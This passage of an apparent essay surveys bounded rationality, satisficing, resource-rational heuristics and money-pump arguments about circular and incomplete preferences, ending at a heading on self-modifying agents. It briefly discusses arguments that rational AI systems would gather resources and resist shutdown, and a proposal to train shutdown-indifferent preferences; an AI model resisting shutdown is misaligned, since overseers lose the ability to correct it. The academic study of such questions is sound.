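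Daoust (2026), in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, presses Carr on this point, arguing that theorists who want robust norms must confirm that the central results about ideal agents also hold in other settings, which they cannot do by studying ideal agents alone. Shannon's method has passed a test of this kind, because people built working chess programs from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems have not yet been tested this way, because they left the bounded version of their model for later.

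## Rationality under limits of time and computation

An agent that followed the formula for ideal action would need about two million years to plan fifty steps with two levers, even on a very fast machine. It would earn more by pulling levers at random. Thinking takes time that an agent could use for something else, so a standard of rationality for real agents has to take that time into account.

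The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon set out this problem in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly calculating agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. He called this bounded rationality, a term that now covers many different accounts. The useful ones let us distinguish an agent that sensibly stops short of the ideal from one that is making a mistake.

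### Satisficing

Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, examines its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of a person who is choosing among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the other five.

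A good aspiration level depends on how much an agent loses by searching. Suppose an agent is viewing flats whose value to it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing reduces its net gain by 2. With an aspiration level of 80, it accepts the first flat worth at least 80. On average, it views five flats, losing 10, and ends up with one worth 90, for a net gain of 80. With an aspiration level of 20 it settles too early, and with one of 95 it views too many flats. In both cases its average net gain is only 57.5.

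The best level is 80 because an agent with a flat worth 80 has a one in five chance of finding a better one at the next viewing, and a better one would be worth 10 more on average. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore 2, exactly what the viewing costs. An agent that accepts a flat worth 82 is not making a mistake, even though better flats exist. Holding out for 95 usually gets the agent a better flat, but it is a mistake because the extra viewings cost more on average than the improvement is worth.

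Economists have since proved that satisficing is the best strategy for certain problems of this kind. But it is only one way to choose, and an agent with a different design might do better. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that Simon's approach never became a general guide to design because it adjusted only the agent's aspiration level.

### The best program for a machine

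Russell and Subramanian, both computer scientists, compare four standards that an agent might meet:

- Perfect rationality: the agent takes the best action at every moment, as if thinking took no time.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
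- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best possible series of computations and then acts. Working out which computations to carry out also takes time, and may be harder than the original decision.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

They define the last of these as follows:

```
l_opt = the program l, among all those that machine M can run,
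        with the highest V(l, M, E)
```

Here E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in them. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. At least one of them would score best in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters. A program that searched the whole game tree would run out of time and lose. Nobody knows which program would score best, but the machine could meet the standard by running it.

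The best program also depends on the environment. Russell and Subramanian imagine an agent with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows it has ten seconds, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time 30 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time, for an expected value of 0.25.

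On this account, an agent is at fault only if a different program on the same machine would have done better. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks and must finish before the next letter arrives. At the best arrival rate, a well-chosen sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. A sorter that used only the single network would therefore not be boundedly optimal.

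The best program for a limited machine need not be a rough copy of an ideal agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium for unbounded agents is to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are simple machines with limited memory. They also suspect that programs designed to eventually find the right answer are poor starting points for programs that act well in the time available.

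### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. They define the best heuristic, or simple method of deciding, as the one that maximises

```
E[u(result)] − E[cost of computing]
```

The result is the decision, judgement or change of belief that the heuristic produces, and u is its utility. The cost is what the agent could have gained by using the same time and mental effort elsewhere. E is the expected value. The choice is limited to heuristics that the person's brain can carry out. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes the same trade-off as a series of small decisions about whether to think further or stop and act.

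This formula assumes that the heuristic suits the true environment. Lieder and Griffiths also give a version for agents that know little about their environment. It averages over all the environments consistent with what the agents know. A heuristic can be the best choice given that information and still do badly in the true environment.

Researchers can easily misuse the formula by assuming that thinking takes so much time or effort that almost any foolish choice looks optimal. Lieder and Griffiths propose first specifying the problem, the available mental operations, and the time and effort each one takes. Researchers then derive the best method and test it against what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise their assumptions and try again. But repeatedly adjusting the assumed time and effort until the behaviour looks optimal does not show that it is.

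The method can find real faults when researchers measure the costs separately. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, researchers can calculate how much evidence people should gather to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much, although psychologists often conclude that people think too little. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that the method sometimes turns into a claim that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

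### How many samples to draw

A driver going to an airport can take a bridge or a tunnel. She has a good idea of how the traffic tends to behave, but she can't consider every possibility at the junction. She could imagine one way the traffic might turn out, with likelier patterns coming to mind more often, and take the route that is faster in that case. Or she could imagine three or five cases and take the route that is faster in most of them. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculate how many of these cases, or samples, an agent should draw.

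Let *p* be the probability, given everything the driver knows, that the more promising route is faster, so *p* is at least 0.5. An ideal agent takes that route and is right with probability *p*. A driver who draws one sample takes it with probability *p* and the other route with probability 1 − *p*, so she is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.7, she is right with probability 0.58, compared with 0.70 for the ideal agent. If she draws three samples and follows the majority, she takes the more promising route with probability 0.784 and is right with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61.

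Extra samples matter most at values of *p* like this one. If *p* is close to 0.5, even the ideal agent does little better than guessing, and if it is close to 1, the first sample almost always gives the right answer. Vul and colleagues assume that the agent does not know *p* and treats all values from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. Its average accuracy is then 0.50 if it guesses, 0.667 with one sample, 0.70 with three and 0.714 with five. The ideal agent averages 0.75, so a single sample gives two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

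Now suppose the agent faces a long run of such choices and each sample takes time. In one of Vul and colleagues' examples, the agent has 100 seconds, and each choice and each sample takes one second. It earns $1 for each right choice and loses nothing for a wrong one. If it guesses every time, it can make 100 choices and expect to earn $50. If it draws one sample before each choice, it can make only 50 choices and would have to get them all right to earn $50, so it should guess.

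Acting usually takes longer than imagining one outcome. The next table gives the expected results for an hour in which each action takes ten seconds and each sample takes one second. It omits even numbers of samples because they can produce ties and are never the best choice.

| Samples per choice | Choices per hour | Average accuracy | Earnings if errors are free | Earnings if each error costs $1 |
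|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 50.0% | $180 | $0 |
| 1 | 327 | 66.7% | $218 | $109 |
| 3 | 277 | 70.0% | $194 | $111 |
| 5 | 240 | 71.4% | $171 | $103 |

When errors are free, the agent earns the most by drawing one sample and acting on it. When each error costs $1, drawing three samples is slightly better. With free errors, one sample remains best as long as acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as sampling. (Vul and colleagues put the lower limit at 2, but the averages above imply 3.) If acting takes more than 39 times as long, the agent should draw more samples.

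An agent that draws one sample looks irrational if we watch it closely. It gives different answers to the same question on different occasions, and when *p* is 0.7 it takes the less promising route 30 per cent of the time. This behaviour could be efficient or careless. One way to tell is to raise the stakes, because an efficient agent would then think for longer. Vul and colleagues compared 25 earlier studies and found that people chose more like the ideal agent when they had more money to gain by doing so, with a correlation of 0.61. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is only moderately strong evidence.

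Vul and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how long a sample takes, about a tenth of the time taken to act, is speculation. Their model also assumes that all errors are equally bad. In Russian roulette, an agent that imagines one outcome will overlook the bullet five times out of six, and one that imagines three will still overlook it 58 per cent of the time. Whenever either agent overlooks the bullet, it will pull the trigger for a small reward. They suggest that an agent could avoid this by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which might also explain why people overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

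### Rationally shaped systems

In Omohundro's slides *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an ideal agent, the "rational shaper", designs a limited system to act in its place. The limited system has a mental state, which it updates after each sensation and which determines its next action. The shaper picks the system with the highest expected utility from a class of possible systems that all stay within some limit on memory or time. The chosen system does not have to calculate utilities itself.

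The earlier problem of the two levers is a simple example. Lever 1 pays 60 per cent of the time, and lever 2 pays either always or never. If the system can have only one mental state, it has to pull the same lever every time, so the shaper makes it pull lever 1, for an expected 1.2 payouts in two pulls. If the system can have two mental states, the shaper makes it start with lever 2 and switch to lever 1 if it gets nothing. That earns an expected 1.3 payouts, as much as the ideal agent gets, though the system only follows a rule.

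Omohundro then sketches how the best design changes as the available computation grows, with utility rising along the way:

1. Constant action: the system always does the same thing.
2. Stimulus-response: it reacts to what it senses.
3. Simple learning: it adjusts its reactions after experience.
4. Episodic memory: it stores particular past events and uses them later.
5. Deliberation: it compares possible actions before choosing.
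6. Meta-reasoning: it also reasons about how to deliberate.
7. Self-improvement: it changes its own design.
8. Full rationality: it follows the formula for ideal action.

The order is plausible, but the chart isn't based on data, and it compares designs without describing how a system gets from one to the next. If someone gave the one-state system a second mental state, it would keep pulling lever 1 because it would have no way to use the new state. The shaper would have to redesign it.

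Only the self-improving system contains a process of change. Omohundro claims on a later slide that systems will converge on the most rational design for their resources, but the chart does not support this. Bounded optimality is similarly limited as a theory of change, because it identifies the best program without explaining how a machine running a worse one would switch to it.

### The regress objection

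Finding the best use of limited computation also takes computation. In the game where errors cost $1, an agent that draws three samples earns about $1.70 an hour more than one that draws a single sample. But the agent has to work that out, and if the calculation takes more than 55 seconds of a one-hour game, it would have earned more by drawing one sample each time without calculating. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worth doing, but the estimate takes time too, and so does deciding whether to make it.

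Russell and Subramanian respond by choosing a program for the agent's whole life instead of the best computation for each decision. A designer can work out the right number of samples once, and the agent can use the answer for thousands of hours. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar argument about people. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of the problem, so people can usually rely on a simple rule without discovering it on the spot.

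These replies work as a defence of the standard, because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one is the best, whether or not anyone can find it. They are less convincing as an account of how an agent improves, because human designers also have limited time and evolution does not search every possible brain. Lieder and Griffiths accept that these processes are limited and that we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

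In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues conclude that an agent's way of deciding must have an inflexible core that does not deliberate about how much to deliberate. Slower processes such as evolution may supply this core. An agent that tries to improve its own thinking therefore has to rely at some point on a rule it has not checked.

### Ecological rationality

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues question whether rational choices must be consistent with one another. On their view, known as ecological rationality, a method of choosing is good if it succeeds in the environment where the agent uses it. Consistency is a separate matter and may not be important.

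The flat-hunter with the circular preferences shows why someone might think this. It prefers whichever flat is better on more points, a heuristic that psychologists call tallying. Another heuristic, take-the-best, decides by the most informative cue and ignores the rest. An agent using it might compare flats by commute alone, and it couldn't have circular preferences because it would rank all flats on a single scale. But if the flat-hunter's three rankings are unrelated, tallying produces a circle in one in 18 sets of three flats, on average.

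Suppose now that a flat's real value to the agent is a weighted sum of its scores for rent, size and commute. The differences between two flats on the three counts are unrelated to one another and follow the same bell curve. This is how often each method picks the better of two flats:

| Method | All three count equally | Commute counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying | 84% | 80% |
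| Commute alone | 70% | 86% |

If all three count equally, the agent whose choices can be circular chooses better than the one whose choices never are. If commute matters much more than the rest, the second agent chooses better. This fits Bhui and colleagues' description of when each heuristic works well. Simple heuristics are also quick to learn. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) found that agents make substantial progress in learning them from only a few examples.

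A supporter of resource rationality can accept all of this, because in some environments tallying may score highest on expected utility minus a penalty for thinking. Bhui and colleagues cite work that derives both heuristics from Bayesian inference with extreme starting assumptions. In that case, the two schools disagree less about which heuristics are good than about whether calling them optimal is useful.

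The table also assumes that each flat has a fixed value to the agent, which allows it to count a choice as a success. Gigerenzer's view needs a standard of this kind too. If the agent had only its circular preferences, no flat would be better overall and there would be no successes to count. We can judge an agent without checking its consistency when the environment supplies a test, such as money earned or a correct answer, but consistency is harder to ignore when the question is what the agent itself prefers. *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) traces this continuing dispute through economics, psychology, public policy and philosophy.

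### Six ways of becoming better adapted

None of these standards includes an account of how agents come to meet it. Bhui and colleagues bring together six processes, which they call dynamics, that lead agents to behave adaptively. Three work within an individual and three within a population.

| Dynamic | What it changes | Typical time | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | A single judgement or decision | Seconds to hours | The agent has false beliefs about the world or its own abilities |
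| Learning | What the agent does in later decisions | Hours to years | Feedback is late, missing or misleading |
| Development | The agent's body and mental capacities | Years, and over 20 for self-control | The environment changes after the agent has adapted to it |
| Market selection | Which agents hold the resources | Seconds to centuries | Rational traders gain by copying irrational ones |
| Cultural evolution | The beliefs, skills and customs that people pass on | Up to thousands of years | People copy one another and ignore what they know themselves |
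| Genetic evolution | The traits that a population inherits | Thousands to millions of years | The population has too little variation to select from |

Population-level processes can make behaviour more rational overall without improving any individual. If traders who forecast badly lose money, market prices may become more accurate even though every trader forecasts as before. Cultural evolution can improve individuals' behaviour, but they may not understand why it works. A hunter who copies a respected neighbour's technique may end up doing what careful calculation would have led them to do.

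These processes also affect one another. Evolution gives infants some expectations about objects and people, which help them learn from little experience. Behaviour that animals first have to learn may also become easier to learn, or even innate, over many generations. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

Bhui and colleagues use a small model to show that thinking can make learning either more or less valuable. An agent predicts some quantity from a long list of features, each less important than the one before. It has *n* past observations and pays attention only to the first *k* features. Apart from noise that no agent could predict, its average squared error is roughly

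```
σ² × k/n  +  1/k
```

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is the error from estimating the effects of *k* features with limited data, and the second is the error from ignoring the other features.

Let σ² be 1. With 25 observations, an agent that attends to five features has an error of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If it thinks harder and attends to ten, its error rises to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. With 400 observations, the same change cuts its error from about 0.21 to about 0.13. Considering more features therefore helps only if the agent has enough experience to judge how much each one matters. The agent could instead use its effort to imagine more observations. If these were as good as real ones, they would reduce the first term in the same way, and the agent would gain less from experience.

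## Whether losses from inconsistency push an agent towards consistency

The flat-hunter from the opening example prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it holds C, and a trader offers it three swaps at a price of 1 each. It accepts them all, exchanging C for B, B for A, and A for C. It now has the flat it started with and is 3 poorer. The trader has given up nothing and can offer the same swaps again.

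Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces this kind of example to 1955. In his retelling, a dean gets a new professor to trade through three job contracts and back to the first, and collects $20 at each exchange. Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that circular preferences are irrational. Other writers use them to predict that an agent with circular preferences will lose money, and that the losses will push it towards consistent preferences. This prediction is causal, and an agent could be irrational for a very long time without anything causing it to change.

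### Keeping circular preferences and the money

The trader's scheme works on an agent that treats each swap as its last choice. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that an agent could look at the whole sequence of swaps first. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the simple version of the scheme.

Suppose the agent would pay a little more than 1 for each swap, and knows that the trader will make these three offers and leave as soon as the agent refuses one. The agent reasons backwards. At the third offer it would hold A, and it would accept C. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with C, so it would refuse that offer and keep B. Accepting the first offer means ending up with B, which it prefers to C, so it pays 1 for B and then refuses the second offer.

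With four offers, the same reasoning leads the agent to decline the first swap, because accepting would leave it with A in the end, and it prefers the C it already has. In general, it makes one swap if the number of offers is odd and none if it is even, so the agent never pays to get back what it had.

A cleverer trader can still exploit this agent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a sequence that does so. The agent again holds C, and the trader leaves once it accepts an offer:

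1. Pay 1 and keep C.
2. Swap C for A, free.
3. Swap C for B, free.

At the third offer the agent would take B. Refusing the second offer means getting B, so the agent would take A, which it prefers. Refusing the first offer means getting A, and the agent prefers C to A even at a price of 1. It therefore pays 1 to keep C, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a trader who adds more stages can raise the price above $1,000,000, provided that small changes in money do not alter the agent's preferences. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) had already described a pump for agents that look ahead, but it required the agent to keep trusting its future rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson's version does not require this.

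The new sequence doesn't work on the short-sighted agent that lost 3 in the old one. That agent won't pay for a flat it already has, refuses A because it prefers C, and accepts B for free. So the trader has to know how the agent chooses as well as what it prefers.

An agent can also decide in advance to refuse every offer and keep to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson examines six versions of it and rejects them all as defences of circular preferences. He thinks an agent that sticks to the plan while preferring to accept B acts irrationally, because its preference already takes into account everything it cares about. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, it has given up the preferences that the plan was meant to protect. Rabinowicz likewise accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but denies that rationality requires resoluteness.

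These objections matter less for the prediction, because an agent that keeps to its plan keeps its money whether or not the objections are correct. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, proposes versions of resolute choice that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time, in which the agent's successive selves cooperate.

| How the agent chooses | Result of the three paid swaps | Result of the sequence that opens with a fee |
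|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer alone | Flat C, 3 poorer | Flat B, nothing paid |
| Looks ahead | Flat B, 1 poorer | Flat C, 1 poorer |
| Plans to refuse everything | Flat C, nothing paid | Flat C, nothing paid |

All three agents have the same circular preferences, but only two of the six cases involve the agent paying for something it already had.

### From losing money to changing preferences

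To get from the money pump to a consistent agent, the argument needs all of the following premises:

1. The agent meets trades that exploit its preferences.
2. It notices the loss and traces it to its preferences.
3. It minds the loss enough to act.
4. It can change its preferences.
5. Changing them costs it less than other defences, such as refusing the trades.

The research group AI Impacts gives a similar list of conditions in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). In this debate, a coherence argument is any argument that an agent can lose things it values if its preferences break the axioms of expected utility. AI Impacts concludes that agents with preferences face some pressure towards coherence, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter.

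Many agents will never be offered the trades that would exploit them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefits. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods. If the circular preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone who can obtain it is a threat. Losses can also arise without an exploiter, as when a tenant moves three times in a changing market and pays for three removal vans. Bales thinks such losses give an agent reason to avoid only the sequences of choices that are likely to occur naturally.

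The problem is hard to notice because each swap looked like an improvement. The agent sees the loss only if it remembers what it started with, and it then has to find the cause. If it has 1,000 options and always prefers one of any two, it must compare all 499,500 pairs to be certain that its preferences contain no circle.

Whether an agent minds losing money through its choices depends on what it wants. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline has not exploited them if they wanted the trip. AI Impacts adds that an agent might instead infer from its losses that losing the money was good, since each exchange was good. The flat-hunter can't justify its losses this way if it cares only about its money and the flat it ends up with.

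People usually cannot drop a preference just by deciding to. A program that can edit its own code might be able to (see the next section). If the agent cannot change itself, its makers may be able to change it.

The weakest premise is that repairing inconsistent preferences takes less effort than the alternatives. Bales gives several reasons to doubt it. Making preferences fully consistent takes computation, and a designer could put the same effort into other improvements. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose money to frauds, threats and better-informed traders, so lessons in finance might protect an agent more than consistency would.

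Repairing its preferences also has a drawback by the agent's own standards. Suppose the flat-hunter builds a successor that prefers A to C, which removes the circle. Bales observes that such a successor will pay to exchange C for A, although the original agent prefers C. Suppose also that the original would pay 2 to have C instead of A, and that its successor will face 100 ordinary choices between those two flats for every money pump it meets. The original would have paid a total of 200 to prevent the successor's choices of A, while escaping the pump saves it 3. In that case, it would do better to keep its preferences and be wary of traders.

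Company boards may be a real example of this. Three directors with consistent preferences can produce circular ones by majority vote, just as the flat-hunter does by counting rent, size and commute. Many boards vote this way even though their companies compete hard. Bales infers that exploitation is rarely a problem for them, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the risk. He admits the example is only suggestive. Boards also control their own agendas, so they may be using one of the easier defences.

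Even an agent that met all five conditions might not come to maximise expected utility, because nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk. It violates the axiom, and its behaviour may look foolish, but it never suffers a certain loss, because each penny reduces its risk. Bales suggests that an AI system designed to prevent suffering could behave this way if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

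Bales keeps the weaker claim that pressure to perform well will tend to make AI systems behave more like agents that nobody can exploit. This would happen mainly in situations that the systems often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. The claim is plausible, and it allows for plenty of inconsistency in other situations.

The five premises describe an agent that corrects its own inconsistencies. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists this as one of three ways coherence arguments could affect real agents. The other two are that whatever produces the agent, whether a designer or a selection process, may favour coherence, and that coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Neither requires the agent to notice anything. For example, a firm whose purchasing program keeps buying and reselling the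 same goods at a loss will rewrite the program. But Grace also notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, so the combined force on them cannot have been very strong.

### Whether coherence predicts any behaviour

Suppose losses did turn agents into maximisers of expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this alone would not let us predict their behaviour. His example is a robot that just twitches. The robot maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact twitches it makes, in the circumstances in which it makes them, and 0 to everything else.

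One can find consistent preferences to fit any behaviour, including that of an agent caught in a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays to exchange an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Perhaps it likes bananas best at the time of the first trade, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third. If so, it has broken no axiom and got what it wanted each time.

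Shah concluded that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour, by which he means roughly what we would intuitively recognise as pursuing a goal. This matters for arguments like Omohundro's, which predict that rational machines will gather resources and resist being switched off, because the twitching robot does neither.

Grace replies that a prediction only has to change the probabilities, so coherence may make twitching much less likely even if the two are logically compatible. Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, so inventing a utility function to fit its behaviour does not show that the agent has that function.

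She illustrates this with an assistant program buying a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except the evenings. It now pays $6 for access that is no better than it had for $5. If the program actually wants good access and low prices, and weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could instead say that it wanted this exact series of purchases.

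She makes the same point with another example, two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happily sitting together. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look identical from outside, but only the second couple have a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

Grace expects an agent that resolves its conflicting preferences to keep roughly the same goals and pursue them more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. For example, if it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for some peculiar sequence of balls. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it depends on the agent having had something like ordinary goals to begin with.

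Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in the comments on Grace's essay that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility internally. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn how a liver works. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that use but thought the concept would mislead anyone designing a mind.

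Ngo's criticism is strongest for people and neural networks, where it is unclear which internal states count as preferences. Grace falls back on behaviour when trying to define the term. The criticism is weaker for a simple program that stores its preferences as a list, because an engineer can read the list and see that the preferences are circular.

Shah also replied, and he and Grace disagreed less than it had seemed. He had objected to inferring from a theorem that a superintelligent agent must care about something. Grace was discussing agents that already have goals in the weak sense of sometimes being drawn towards certain outcomes. Shah agreed that coherence arguments give such an agent a reason to pursue its goals more consistently. Neither claimed to know how strong that reason is.

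Another way to respond to the twitching robot example is to limit what the utility function may refer to. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this by considering only an agent's values over the state of the world at some final time. Suppose an agent can reach either a red or a green room from each of two corridors. If it goes to the red room from one corridor and to the green room from the other, it cannot strictly prefer either room as its final state. With this limit, coherence rules out some combinations of choices and preferences. But the limit is an assumption about what the agent wants, and Bales argues that any informative version of the argument needs an assumption of this kind.

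In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposed asking whether treating a system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. This works well for a chess program, because we can guess its next move by looking for a good one. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts just as well as treating the robot as a maximiser, and is much shorter. Shah thought this was a reasonable account of why systems seem goal-directed but a poor guide to whether they are dangerous, since some of his relatives find it easiest to predict their laptops by assuming they have goals.

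### Incomplete preferences

Circular preferences are an obvious fault, but an agent may also have no preference between two options. An indifferent agent would prefer whichever option came with a small bonus, while an agent with a preferential gap would still have no preference. For example, an agent with a gap between mushroom and anchovy pizza prefers neither, even when a coin is added to one of them. Its preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them.

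Suppose this agent has a mushroom pizza. It could swap the mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and then pay 1 to swap back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent ends up with its original pizza and is 1 poorer. This is a weak money pump, because the agent's preferences don't require it to accept the second swap. If it keeps the anchovy pizza, the trader has only exchanged one pizza for another.

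Gustafsson constructs a pump that leaves the agent no such freedom, provided it is cautious. A cautious agent avoids any option that could leave it with something worse than the alternative and could not leave it with anything it prefers. The agent starts with mushroom, and the trader leaves once it accepts an offer:

1. Pay 1 and keep the mushroom.
2. Pay 2 and keep the mushroom.
3. Take anchovy, free.
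4. Take anchovy and pay 1.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps the mushroom and pays nothing. At the fourth offer, it has a gap between paying 1 for anchovy and keeping the mushroom, so it might do either. Refusing free anchovy at the third offer therefore risks paying for anchovy later, with no chance of getting anything it prefers to free anchovy, so the cautious agent would accept. At the second offer, it has a gap between paying 2 for the mushroom and taking the free anchovy at the next offer, so again it might do either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying 2 for the mushroom instead of 1, so the agent accepts and pays 1 to keep the mushroom it could have kept for free.

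Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that AI safety researchers have overstated what such results show. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. It does not show that agents that violate the axioms will suffer avoidable losses. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rely on further assumptions that may be false.

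Gustafsson's argument assumes that the agent ignores options it can no longer have. Thornley drops this assumption and suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can safely refuse the first offer. It will not pay 2 for the mushroom after refusing to pay 1, or pay for anchovy after refusing it for free. It ends up with one of the two pizzas and all its money, and it still has the gap.

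Against rules of this kind, Gustafsson argues that the free anchovy is gone by the fourth offer, so the agent has no reason to let it affect the decision. He may be right that an agent can break the rule without being irrational. But as *There are no coherence theorems* notes, philosophers want to know what rationality requires, whereas AI safety researchers want to know what advanced agents will do. For the second purpose, it is enough that an agent could follow the rule, and a programmer could add it to an agent that remembers what it has refused. Bales leaves the question open but suspects that the pump against incomplete preferences works as an argument about behaviour.

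In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen generalised the defence. His agent compares whole plans and never follows one when it prefers another that it could have followed. His results hold however long or complicated the series of choices is. They show that avoiding certain losses does not require complete preferences, so it is false that every agent must either maximise a utility function or waste resources.

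An agent may still gain by completing its preferences. John Wentworth once used the pizza example to argue that incomplete preferences were harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell withdraw that claim and argue that such preferences lead to a dominated strategy, one that is worse for the agent than another it could have followed.

A third pizza shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a gap between anchovy and each of the others. There is a one in two chance that it will hold mushroom and be able to swap it for anchovy. Otherwise, it will hold anchovy and be able to swap it for pepperoni. If it refuses to trade whenever it has no preference, it has an equal chance of ending up with mushroom or anchovy. If it commits in advance to making both swaps, it has an equal chance of anchovy or pepperoni, which is a better gamble because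 it prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

The gain is real, but the agent sees it only before it knows which pizza it holds. Once it knows, the swap brings it nothing it prefers, because it gets either anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy. Beforehand, it sees an advantage by comparing the two gambles and ignoring the chance of anchovy that they share. That comparison uses the independence axiom, which is itself in doubt for agents with gaps in their preferences.

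*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if an agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with another plausible principle, negative dominance. Under negative dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

Suppose a coin toss gives an agent two apples for an orange on heads, and two oranges for an apple on tails. The agent thinks an apple may be worth anything from a third of an orange to three oranges, so it has a gap between each exchange and keeping what it has. On average, the agent gains half an apple and half an orange from the toss, which is an improvement at every value in that range. An agent that compares gambles by expected value will therefore prefer the toss, although it prefers neither result to what it already has.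 The paper proposes keeping negative dominance and giving up independence. The three-pizza case does not violate negative dominance, because the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but an agent without independence would need some other reason to make the commitment.

The agent can also get the benefit without filling its gaps. A gap lets it either accept or refuse a swap, so it can plan to make both swaps and leave its preferences as they are. It will then appear to rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Readers of Petersen's work have debated whether such planning would gradually make all of an agent's choices look as if its preferences had no gaps. The answer matters for Thornley's proposal to train AI systems to have gaps between being shut down earlier and later, so that they will not spend resources to influence the timing.

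In the example with four offers, an agent that has refused free anchovy will keep its mushroom pizza when the trader offers anchovy for 1, but an agent that has refused free mushroom may pay 1 for anchovy. No fixed ranking of the pizzas explains both choices, yet neither agent has suffered a loss that would push it to adopt one.

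## Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own code can search its design for faults and repair them before a trader exploits them to take its money. This is self-modification, which covers any change an agent makes to its own goals, beliefs or decision rule, as well as building a successor to act in its place. Self-modification can make an agent more rational only if the agent wants to remove its faults and can tell an improvement from a mistake.

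### Omohundro's argument for self-repair

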